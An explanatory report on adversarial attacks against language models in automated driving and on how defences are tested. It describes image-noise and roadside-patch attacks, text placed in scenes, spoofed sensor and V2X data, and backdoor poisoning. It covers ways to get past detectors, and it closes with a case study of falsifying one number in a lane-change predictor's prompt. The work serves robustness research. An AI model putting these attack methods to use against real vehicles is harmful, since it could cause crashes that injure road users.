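# Defending Language-Model-Based Driving Systems Against Adversarial Inputs

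## Language models in driving systems and the ways to mislead them

An automated driving system turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Researchers and carmakers have recently added language models to such systems, hoping that general knowledge learned from text will help a car in situations that its driving data barely covers. A large language model (LLM) learns to continue text, and in a driving system it receives a description of the scene in words and numbers. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, which a vision encoder turns into vectors that the language model can process. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs actions or a path, with or without text. As with other neural networks, someone can often make these models err by deliberately altering the input within limits that keep the change small or plausible. Researchers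 call the altered input an adversarial input.

### From sensing to control

The robotaxi operator Waymo (2024) says its system perceives its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do, then plans and navigates the journey. For perception, lidar measures the shape of the scene with laser pulses, radar tracks speed, and cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. The system uses these readings to build a list of objects with positions and velocities. Trajectory prediction forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

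Each stage relies on the one before it, so an error in an early stage can cause errors in later ones. If perception wrongly detects that the car in the next lane is drifting sideways, prediction may forecast that it will cut in, and the planner may brake hard on an open motorway.

### Four places for a language model

*Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model, that forecasts a vehicle's positions and lane changes from a written description of highway traffic.

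A vision-language model (VLM) can also answer questions about camera images. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke gives the example of asking whether one may park at a certain spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m. The VLM answers that parking is allowed for up to an hour. Lingo-1, a prototype from the British company Wayve, uses the same ability to explain a vehicle's driving decisions in ordinary language.

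In a third arrangement, the model acts as an agent that chooses manoeuvres. Wang and Liu cite two such research frameworks, DriveLLM and DiLu, in which a language model reasons about a rare or complicated situation and suggests an action, which other software carries out.

The fourth arrangement maps images to a path. EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini, takes camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the vehicle's recent motion written as text. It returns waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next.

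A model's place in the driving system affects how directly its errors can cause harm. A wrong answer about parking harms nobody until a person or another program acts on it, whereas a wrong path is only one step from controlling the car.

### Which road vehicles carry such models

Waymo uses a VLM as an adviser. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a main model with two parallel parts. A fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower Driving VLM, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera data. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the vehicle's trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The full-size models are too big to run in the vehicle,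 so Waymo distils them by training smaller models to reproduce their behaviour, and runs those on board.

Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own, so they supply semantic "hints". A separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. In this design, an attacker who fools the VLM corrupts one signal among several. Neither post reports a test against adversarial inputs, so there is no public measurement of how much protection the design gives.

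Two Chinese carmakers have gone further and put VLAs into cars they sell. XPENG rolled out its VLA 2.0 system in March 2026 (XPENG, *AI Transforms the World*, 2026). According to XPENG (2026), earlier VLAs translate what the cameras see into language-based reasoning and then into an action, while VLA 2.0 goes directly from vision to action. Despite the name, language probably plays little part in its driving. The company describes it as a supervised system, meaning a human driver must watch the road, and names Volkswagen as its first customer in China. At an event in November 2026, XPENG presented a wider architecture in which VLA 2.0 is the fast layer and a slower layer plans tasks with a vision-language model. By then, XPENG had begun driverless robotaxi tests with passengers.

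Li Auto's releases show the scale of deployment. Li Auto (2025) scheduled its VLA Driver model for release to all users of its AD Max driver-assistance package in September 2025, and its annual report lists the model as standard equipment on the i8 and i6. A year later, Li Auto (2026) sent a successor, MACH VLA 2.0, over the air to nearly one million vehicles. The company planned to start rolling out version 2.5 in November 2026.

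The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies models for other firms to build on. Its Alpamayo 2 Super is an open VLA with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA reports that 32 billion belong to a reasoning model and 2 billion to a component that generates the path. NVIDIA intends the large model for the cloud and smaller distilled versions for vehicles. Because the large model is open, an attacker can study it to find inputs that mislead it, and those inputs may also mislead the distilled versions.

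Published defence experiments mostly use research models, such as Llama 2 predictors and VLMs built for driving like Dolphins and DriveLM. Researchers typically give these models recorded or simulated scenes and score the answer or the path. The test setup usually has no lidar, map or independent trajectory check to catch the model's mistakes. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence about the research model but only weak evidence about how a complete car would perform.

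### What an attacker can reach

Camera images are the channel that researchers have studied most. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, set out the two standard forms of attack. They write a driving VLM as a function that takes images $I$ and a text prompt $P$ and returns a response, and they assume that the attacker can change only the images. A global perturbation adds faint noise to the whole picture:

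$$I' = I + \delta_{global}, \qquad \|\delta_{global}\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $I'$ is the altered image, $\delta_{global}$ is the noise, and $\epsilon$ is the limit the attacker must keep it within. The subscript $p$ determines how the noise is measured. With $p = \infty$, the usual choice, no single colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

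An attack can succeed with a very small noise budget. CLIP, the model behind many vision encoders, classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of several captions and choosing the closest. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports tests with a budget of $\epsilon = 1/255$, one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The attack runs for ten rounds. In each round, it calculates which change to each pixel would raise the model's error, takes a small step in that direction, and trims the noise to fit the budget. CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on photographs of pets, and from 58.5% to 1.1% on a collection of everyday scenes. None of the nine datasets tested is a driving dataset, but driving models that use CLIP as their encoder start with the same weakness. In practice, the attack is limited by access, because noise this faint has to be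 added to the image data after the camera has taken the picture, which someone at the roadside cannot do.

A patch suits the roadside better. The attacker leaves most of the scene alone and replaces one region completely:

$$I' = (1 - M) \odot I + M \odot \delta_{patch}$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones, with ones where the patch lies, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term therefore keeps the original picture outside the patch, and the second inserts the pattern $\delta_{patch}$ inside it. There is no budget $\epsilon$ because the attacker can use any colors in the patch; only its area and position are limited. A printed patch must also work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Peng and colleagues cite PhysPatch, an attack that used patches on road signs to mislead multimodal models from varying viewing angles, and AdvRoad, in which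 posters styled like the road surface made a perception system detect obstacles that did not exist.

Text in the scene reaches the model through the same camera, but its effect depends on what the words mean. A VLM can read, so a poster may give it false information or words that it treats as an instruction. Wang and Liu mention attacks on driving VLMs that place misleading words in images. The pixel budget describes such attacks poorly, since the letters can be large, sharp and legible to people.

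Attackers can also use sensor and vehicle-to-vehicle data. They may spoof a sensor, for instance by sending it false signals, or corrupt the radio messages in which vehicles and roadside equipment share positions and speeds (V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything"). A predictor that receives these values as numbers in a prompt has no image to check them against and accepts them as given. A car cannot jump ten metres sideways between two reports, so to avoid detection, false values must stay within what a real vehicle could do.

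Data poisoning is a separate threat, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training examples. One form is the backdoor attack, which trains the model to behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, and then to give a harmful output. BadVLMDriver, which Peng and colleagues cite, used physical triggers against driving VLMs. Defences that look for altered inputs do not address backdoors, because the fault is in the model's parameters and the trigger can be a genuine object or phrase in an unaltered scene. A check on the resulting manoeuvre might still stop the attack.

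### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and calculate which change to the input does the most damage. The ten-step attack on CLIP works this way. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. They can search by trial and error, or build the attack on a different model they have access to and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that misleads one model to mislead another. Repeated queries can also help them train an imitation of a closed model and develop the attack on that.

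White-box tests are harder on a defence than black-box tests, and public research models make them easy to run. A carmaker can keep its model's parameters secret, but this protects the system less if the vision encoder is public. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence, and an adaptive attacker optimises against the model and the defence together.

### How experiments measure harm and protection

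The measures below recur in the experiments. Unless an example names its source, the figures are invented for illustration.

- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs nobody has altered. In Fu's comparison a training defence called TeCoA raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked pet photographs from 1.0% to 38.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 62.1%.
- F1 combines precision (the share of a model's alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real events it catches) in their harmonic mean. A predictor with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 on lane changes has an F1 of about 0.62.
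- Root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses weigh more. Position errors of 1 and 7 metres give an RMSE of 5 metres.
- Average displacement error (ADE) is the plain average distance between predicted and actual positions; the same two errors give 4 metres. For Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA reports 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds, counting only the best of six predicted paths.
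- False alarms are clean inputs that a detector flags as attacks. A rate of 1% sounds low, but at ten images a second it means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.
- Latency is the time that a model or defence takes to respond. At 108 km/h a delay of 100 milliseconds costs three metres of road.

Improvements on different measures cannot be compared directly. A defence that cuts RMSE by 20% may be as good as one that raises accuracy by 20 points, or it may be much better or worse.

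### Families of defence

Fu sorts defences for VLMs by what they change: the model's parameters during training, parameters or prompts while the model is in use, or only the input and its vectors. That scheme suits image classifiers. A car also has other sensors to compare and a manoeuvre to inspect before it acts, so for driving a division by place in the chain is more useful:

- Training defences continue a model's training on adversarial inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly.
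- Input checks test whether an image, a piece of text or a reported vehicle state is plausible, and sanitisation alters a suspect input, for example by masking a patch.
- Averaging combines a model's outputs over many noisy copies of one input, while ensembles combine or compare several models or sensors.
- Decision checks examine the proposed manoeuvre or path against physical limits and traffic rules, whatever input led to it.

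## Why a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows it

The easiest way to test any of these defences is to take attack images made for the undefended model, feed them to the defended one, and count how many still cause an error. Most defences do well on this test, but the result is weak evidence because an attacker who learns of the defence can make new images with it in mind.

### Replaying old attacks and optimising new ones

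He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the first kind of attacker static and the second adaptive. The difference is easiest to see when the defence is a step that cleans the image before the model receives it. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the cleaning step, $x$ the image, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The static attacker looks for the noise $\delta$ that does the most damage to the model alone:

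$$\delta_{static} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The experimenter then checks the answer $f(g(x+\delta_{static}))$. The cleaning step enters only at this point, so the search never favoured noise that could survive it. The adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the search:

$$\delta_{adaptive} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(g(x+\delta)), y)$$

One defence from 2018 compresses a picture to its strongest frequency components and rebuilds it, which tends to erase changes to a few scattered pixels. The original tests applied the compression to attack images made for the plain classifier, and the claimed accuracy on handwritten digits was over 75% with up to 55 altered pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack whose search includes the compression step. A typical successful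 attack then had to alter 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed against a model with no defence.

A single successful attack refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but even many failed attacks may only mean that the testers searched badly.

### Three rounds of re-testing

Warren He and colleagues re-tested three combinations of weak defences to see whether any combination was strong. The best known, feature squeezing, runs the model on the original image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. If the answers differ too much, it flags the image as an attack. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy in separating attacked from clean images against a static attacker, who does not adapt to the defence. He's team used an adaptive attacker, who does, and found a successful attack for every image they tried. On small colour photographs, the average distortion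 the attack added (the $p = 2$ measure from the previous section) rose from 0.214 without the defence to 0.601 with it, which is still hard to see.

Attacks needed 81% more distortion to beat the second combination, a voting group of specialist classifiers. The third combination, three unrelated detectors, raised the distortion needed from 0.11 to 0.18. Every attack still succeeded, partly because the detectors shared weaknesses. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

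A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven appeared strong only because they disrupted the attacker's calculations, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one in part. They could not show that the other two, which both train the model on adversarial images, were weaker than claimed.

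By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test of some kind. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences and weakened all of them. The original authors had often reused an attack designed for a different defence, or had stopped the search too early. The table shows how much the two later studies weakened some of the defences. The noise limits differ between rows, so the rows cannot be ranked against each other.

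| What the defence does | Accuracy under attack, first report | After re-testing | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Combines models trained to disagree in their errors | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
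| Combines models through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Blends the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Uses adversarially trained detectors, one per class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The defences in the last two rows failed only partially. The blending defence was added to a model that already scored 42.5% without it, so the blending itself contributed almost nothing. The detectors kept real robustness, though less than ordinary adversarial training gives.

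All of these are classifiers of small or everyday pictures. The same pattern has since appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the majority were first reported to have rates near zero.

### How a defence can look stronger than it is

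A white-box attack follows the gradient, the direction of change that raises the model's error fastest. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of sixteen brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. Images that fool the model still exist, but this attack cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues call the effect obfuscated gradients. To get past such a defence, they run the rounding as normal when computing the model's answer, but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

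The pixel-recoding defence in the table failed this way, and it also made adversarial training, a defence that works, less effective. A model that combined the two had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but only 30% when re-tested, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined model did worse because the recoding weakened the attacks it was trained on.

Readers can sometimes tell from the published numbers that an attack was faulty. Attack images borrowed from another model cut the combined defence to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. An attack that still fails when the noise has no limit is equally suspicious, since anyone can defeat a classifier by replacing the whole picture.

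Randomness misleads testers differently. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, an attacker who computes the best noise for one size will find that the next run uses another. The attack has to work on average over the random transformations $t$, and the gradient of that average is simply the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$$

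In practice the attacker draws a handful of transformations at each step and averages the gradients. The resizing defence was originally tested against a small fixed set of sizes, and an attack over many more was thought to be computationally impossible. Averaging cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero. Randomised smoothing also uses random noise, so an attacker must average in the same way.

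Detectors also tend to score well because standard attacks are not designed to produce images that look normal to the detector. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each input and checked whether the model's scores shifted more than they do for clean images. Standard attacks were detectable either because the model was unusually confident in its wrong answer or because a little noise was enough to change that answer. The original paper reported that the check caught 71.4% of attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues designed their attack to match the model's scores for an ordinary picture of another class, detection fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged clean images.

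### The 2020 driving study

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the broadest early comparison on driving models in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They tested five attacks and four defences on three convolutional networks, an older type of image model with no language component. Each network turns a road image into a steering angle between −1 and 1, and an attack counted as a success if it moved the angle by more than 0.3. With white-box access, four attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on every network. The fifth, a simple method that takes five gradient steps, succeeded between 16% and 59% of the time.

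No defence stopped all five attacks:

- Adversarial training cut the five-step attack from 59.2% to 39.3% on one network. The other four attacks stayed above 90% there.
- Defensive distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the outputs and inner values of the old one, cut the five-step attack to about 10% and weakened one other.
- A hardware monitor looked for spikes in the car computer's workload, on the assumption that the attacker runs malware on it. It could notice attacks that compute fresh noise for each frame, but it missed universal patterns, which an attacker prepares in advance and adds to every frame.
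- Feature squeezing caught about 78% of attacks with false alarms on 5% of clean images. A stricter threshold caught nearly all of them and flagged 40% of clean images.

The figures for feature squeezing come from attacks that weren't designed to get past it. Deng and colleagues knew that He and colleagues had beaten this defence, but they left out that attack because it took 20 to 30 seconds per image on handwritten digits, too slow for a moving car. That is a fair reason to leave out noise computed frame by frame, but a poor one for universal patterns, which two of their five attacks used, since an attacker can spend days on a pattern before the car sets off.

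They also advised developers to run several defences together. The re-testing by He and colleagues gives reason to doubt that advice, at least where every defence examines the same camera image.

### Would a roadside attacker know the defence?

A serious objection to testing this way is that a defence that fails against an all-knowing attacker may still be good enough against a less capable one. Someone who fixes a poster to a lamp post probably has no copy of the car's model, cannot send it thousands of trial images, and gets one chance as each car passes.

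Several results support the objection. When Deng and colleagues built attacks on one steering network and tried them on another, the average success rate was about 4%, and the highest was 30%. *UniAda* (2026) compares three attack methods on two end-to-end driving models and reports that all three transfer weakly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) covers commercial car systems that make up at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023, and finds that transferred attacks succeed far less often on them than on academic models.

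However, the same study found attacks that worked every time on the stop-sign function of certain cars, though they did not carry over to speed-limit signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed speed-limit signs made without access to the car's model consistently fooled a commercial system on the road. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), sign patches made for one recognition network misled others in up to 74.0% of cases, but were much less effective against a network with a different architecture.

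Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely the attacker's practice model resembles the target, as Tramèr and colleagues also argue. They warn testers that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so surviving them is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Attackers can easily get a close match to their target when many vehicles share a driving model. Someone who buys or rents one of the Li Auto vehicles that share a model can test attacks on it in private for months, so having only one chance at the roadside matters much less. Attackers can also compute gradients using public vision encoders and open models such as NVIDIA's. Software updates help the defender because an adversarial patch tuned to one version may fail on the next, but a poster can stay up for weeks. If it misled only one passing car in 25, it would still cause about forty errors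 for every thousand cars.

The objection is a good reason to also publish results for a limited attacker, with the limits stated, but it does not justify leaving out the adaptive test. Athalye and colleagues suggest that a credible test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method. That seems a sensible minimum for a car that anyone can buy.

### Questions to put to a result

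Four questions help in reading any published figure. The 78% detection rate for feature squeezing on driving models serves as an example.

- Who optimised the attack, and against what? Deng and colleagues optimised against the steering network alone, so the figure describes an attacker unaware of the detector. If a paper does report an adaptive test, it matters whether the attack included every part of the defence, averaged over any randomness, and ran until more steps stopped helping.
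- With what access? The attackers could read the network's parameters and change its input through malware inside the car. This is far more than a person at the roadside has, except that they made no use of any knowledge of the defence.
- Within what limits? One attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit in many of the re-tests above. Such heavy noise may be easier to detect than faint noise, and a detection rate for noise says nothing about a printed patch.
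- At what clean cost? The detector flagged 5% of unaltered images, and the car has to do something safe each time.

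## A language model that predicts lane changes from text

The Llama 2 model that Wang and Liu studied predicts lane changes using only a written description of the traffic. They measured how much one false number in that description harms the predictions, and compared three changes to the model that might limit the harm.

### The prompt and the forecast

The design comes from *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to use a language model for this task. Both teams started from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and trained it on highD, a set of drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Software turns each recorded moment into a text prompt and pairs it with what the vehicle did next.

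In Wang and Liu's example, a car is in the rightmost lane of a four-lane motorway. The prompt gives its speed (78.52 km/h forwards and 2.05 km/h to the left), its acceleration and size, and six positions from the last two seconds. It then lists the neighbouring cars. In the next lane, the nearest car ahead is 103 metres away and travelling at 85.43 km/h, and the nearest one behind is 60 metres away and travelling at 91.84 km/h. A fixed opening message explains the coordinates and the answer format.

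The model outputs "Left lane change" and one position for each of the next four seconds: (22.07, 0.59), (44.45, 1.08), (66.97, 1.42) and (89.56, 1.61). The first number in each pair is the distance forwards in metres, and the second is the distance to the left in metres.

Training uses the ordinary objective of a language model:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(S_i^* \mid S^*_{<i}, S_{IN})$$

Here $S_{IN}$ is the prompt, $S_i^*$ is the $i$-th piece of the correct answer, and $S^*_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. The loss is small when the model gives each correct piece a high probability. Both teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to each layer.

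The model outputs the lane-change label before the positions, and each part of its answer depends on the parts before it, so a wrong label can shift the predicted path sideways. The LC-LLM experiments suggest that the two outputs support each other. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on both instead of on one alone, F1 for lane changes rose from 94.8 to 97.1 and the sideways error fell from 0.257 to 0.210 metres.

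On unaltered data, LC-LLM scores an F1 of 97.1, compared with 87.7 for an earlier predictor built on a small transformer. The gap is widest three to four seconds before the lane change, when LC-LLM scores 93.0 and the transformer 79.0. The car has barely moved sideways by then, so the model has to rely on data about neighbouring vehicles, which Wang and Liu's attacker falsifies. LC-LLM is also much slower, taking 26.72 seconds to process 32 scenes, while the transformer takes 0.014 seconds.

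### One false number

In Wang and Liu's test, the attacker may change one value for one neighbouring vehicle, such as its speed or distance, by up to 10%, as long as the result stays physically plausible. The black-box attack tries altered prompts and keeps the change that makes the forecast worst. The search is small, with five candidates and at most about ten rounds, or roughly fifty queries per scene.

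This cut F1 from 92 to 81. The error at four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, an increase of 29% (the paper's text gives 19% in one place, which doesn't match its table). These errors are averages of a forward and a sideways RMSE. Most of the increase came from the sideways error, which rose from 0.62 to 0.93 metres, while the forward error rose only from 0.78 to 0.86 metres.

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. F1 was 91 and the error was 0.66 metres, slightly lower than with clean data. The harm therefore comes from choosing the value deliberately, and ordinary measurement noise of this size is not much of a threat to the predictor, at least on these scenes.

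F1 doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. Without an attack, the model recognised every car that was going to stay in its lane, but under attack it recognised 76% of them and predicted a lane change for the rest. Recall fell from 89% to 75% for left changes and stayed at 89% for right changes.

Wider limits mostly made the model predict more false lane changes. When the attacker could alter the value by 30%, F1 fell to 72 and the error reached 1.13 metres. The model recognised only 38% of the lane-keeping cars, although its recall for left changes rose back to 83%. A car that relies on such forecasts might brake for vehicles that are staying in their lanes. Missing a real lane change is probably more dangerous, because the car may not brake when another vehicle cuts in.

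The search seems to have missed the worst changes. A 20% limit allows every change that a 10% limit allows, so a thorough search should do at least as much damage at 20%. Yet the sideways error was 0.89 metres at 20% and 0.93 metres at 10%. Fifty queries may be too few, or the search may have been maximising something other than sideways error. Either way, a more patient attacker might do more harm than was measured here.

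In other respects, the test makes the attack easier than it would be on the road. The search scores each change against the vehicle's true future path, which nobody knows during a real drive. Fifty queries would also take about 40 seconds at LC-LLM's rate of about 0.8 seconds per scene, by which time a four-second forecast is long out of date.

### A smaller model, shorter training and written reasoning

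Wang and Liu compared the standard model with three variants. One uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Another stops fine-tuning after 4,500 steps instead of 7,000, in case long training makes the model depend too heavily on exact values. The third writes out its reasoning before it answers. The attack used each variant's own outputs to search for a damaging change, so the test is adaptive, though it uses the same small search.

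Each cell gives the result without an attack and then under the 10% attack.

| Version | F1 | Error at 4 s (m) | Recall, left changes | Recall, lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 13B model | 92 → 81 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 89% → 75% | 100% → 76% |
| Smaller 7B model | 87 → 80 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 73% → 67% | 100% → 90% |
| 13B, training stopped early | 90 → 84 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 83% → 70% | 100% → 94% |
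| 13B with written reasoning | 95 → 88 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 91% → 70% | 100% → 100% |

The smaller model loses fewer points under attack, which Wang and Liu take as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But its F1 under attack is 80, against 81 for the large model, and its position error without any attack is about as large as the standard model's under attack, so there is no reason to choose it as a defence.

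Stopping training early looks more useful. It lowers F1 by two points on clean data but raises it by three under attack, and it gives the lowest position error under attack of the four versions. It also adds no delay when the car is driving. But the comparison uses only one pair of training runs, and nobody has shown that 4,500 steps would be a good stopping point for another model or dataset.

Written reasoning has the best F1 both with and without the attack, and Wang and Liu call it a promising defence, but its recall makes this less convincing. Under attack, the model with reasoning still recognises every lane-keeping car, which accounts for much of its advantage, but it catches only 70% of left changes, compared with 75% for the standard model. The attack also lowers its recall on left changes by 21 points, the largest drop of any version, compared with 14 for the standard model.

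None of the three variants detects more left changes under attack than the model it was meant to improve. The gap between 75% and 70% may be chance, since it amounts to only about 17 scenes if about a third of the 1,000 test scenes were left changes. Still, the results give no evidence that written reasoning helps a car detect a vehicle about to move left when someone has falsified the data. For right changes, recall under attack was 100% with reasoning and 89% without it. The paper does not explain why the two directions differ so much.

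Reasoning also takes time, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and writes the predicted path last. LC-LLM takes 26.72 seconds to process 32 scenes, including the time to write its reasoning. Peng and colleagues suggest distilling it into a smaller model, which would need its own robustness test.

### Does reasoning spread the risk?

Wang and Liu suggest that reasoning makes the model rely on more of its inputs, so that one false value matters less. Their support for this is a ranking of vulnerable features, based on how often the attack picked each one and how much damage it then did. For the standard model, a few features stand out:

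- the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead, ahead on the left and ahead on the right
- the distances to the vehicle behind and to the one ahead on the left.

With reasoning, the damage was less concentrated in a few features. This fits the explanation, but it could also happen because the attack was less effective. When no change does much harm, the result of a short search depends mostly on which changes it happened to try, so the chosen changes look evenly spread across features.

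The 10% limit also affects the ranking. The attacker can change a speed of 85 km/h by up to 8.5 km/h, but can hardly change a value close to zero. A feature may therefore rank low because the attacker had little room to change it, even if the model depends on it heavily. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which values to check first against this attack, but it is weaker evidence about what the model relies on.

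In LC-LLM, fixed rules generate the reasoning that the model learns to imitate, which points to another explanation. The rules treat a sideways speed above 1.5 km/h or a forward acceleration above 0.4 m/s² as a notable feature. They label a direction "free" if the vehicle ahead in that lane is faster than the car in question and "blocked" if it is slower, for both the car's own lane and neighbouring lanes. In the example scene, the version with reasoning lists the sideways speed of 2.05 km/h, the acceleration of 2.20 m/s² and the free left front, then predicts that the car will move left into the fast lane.

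A small change can matter more when a rule has a sharp threshold. If the attacker cuts the left-front car's speed by 10%, from 85.43 to 76.9 km/h, it falls below the 78.52 km/h of the car being forecast. This single permitted change would reverse a line of the reasoning, because the labelling rule would then give "blocked" instead of "free".

The other two notes in this example describe the car's own motion, which the attacker could not alter. Reasoning may help mainly because it directs the model towards these unaltered values. That would explain why lane-keeping cars remained easy to recognise, since they show little sideways movement. It would also explain the missed left changes, because a car that will change lanes in three or four seconds often shows no sideways movement yet, so the model can rely only on the neighbouring cars. This explanation is a guess, but Wang and Liu's setup could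 test it. They could sort the results by time before the lane change, as Peng and colleagues did for clean data, or let the attacker alter the car's own sideways speed.

The second test would matter in practice. Wang and Liu protect the car's own data because its internal sensors are hard for an outsider to reach. But LC-LLM is meant to forecast what other cars will do, and an automated vehicle learns their speeds and positions through its external sensors or by radio. An attacker who can falsify a neighbour's speed could probably also falsify the speed of the car whose move is being forecast.

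It is also unclear whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. The last line of the reasoning already names the manoeuvre, so the lane-change label that follows may only repeat a decision the model has made. The benefit could come from training, where the rules give the model extra information about each scene. Swapping in reasoning from a different scene would show how much the label depends on the reasoning.

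### What happens when researchers edit the reasoning

Nobody appears to have published that experiment for a text-only lane-change predictor. Several exist for models that produce a path from camera images, and in many of them the reasoning has little influence.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one VLM with and without written reasoning. On a planning scale where 100 is best, the version with reasoning scored 92.56 and the version without it scored 92.58. When they replaced the written decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.39. Removing the text about the car's own motion and route cut the score to 54.56.

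They also tried an attack similar to Wang and Liu's, adding a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed to the motion data in the prompt. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as that velocity alone would carry the car. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path. In every case they inspected, the model's reasoning still supported the correct turn, but its planned path went in the other direction.

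In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how inserted reasoning text affects the path predicted by ORION, a research VLA. Text that had made the model slow down shortened the path. The same text with its words shuffled had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, so the text did not influence the path through its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier relative of the NVIDIA model described at the start, behaves differently. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its predicted path, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. Its reasoning is therefore a more accurate account of the decision, but errors in the reasoning can also affect the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. Without the inserted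 text, it always stopped. The same text had no effect when the obstacle was a car blocking the lane. Alpamayo was trained on real footage and these tests used a simulator, which probably made it rely on the text more than usual.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stated decision in four driving models and compared the shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The largest effect, in Alpamayo 1.5, was 19.46% of the camera effect. That model moved to the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202, but removing its reasoning text affected it more than changing the text's content. Agreement between the text and the path may only mean that both follow from the same input.

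*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. Wang and Liu have evidence only of the first kind. The version trained to reason has higher F1 scores on this test, which would be useful whatever the cause. But this result is a poor basis for a defence that inspects the written reasoning for signs of attack, because the text may look sound while the path is wrong.

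Attackers can also target the text. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that corrupting the text inputs to two Alpamayo models led to about three or four more collisions in closed-loop tests, where each action affects what the model encounters next.

### What the study leaves open

Wang and Liu call their results preliminary. All 1,000 test scenes come from one set of German motorway recordings, with no junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer model might be more or less robust. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on a newer text-based predictor.

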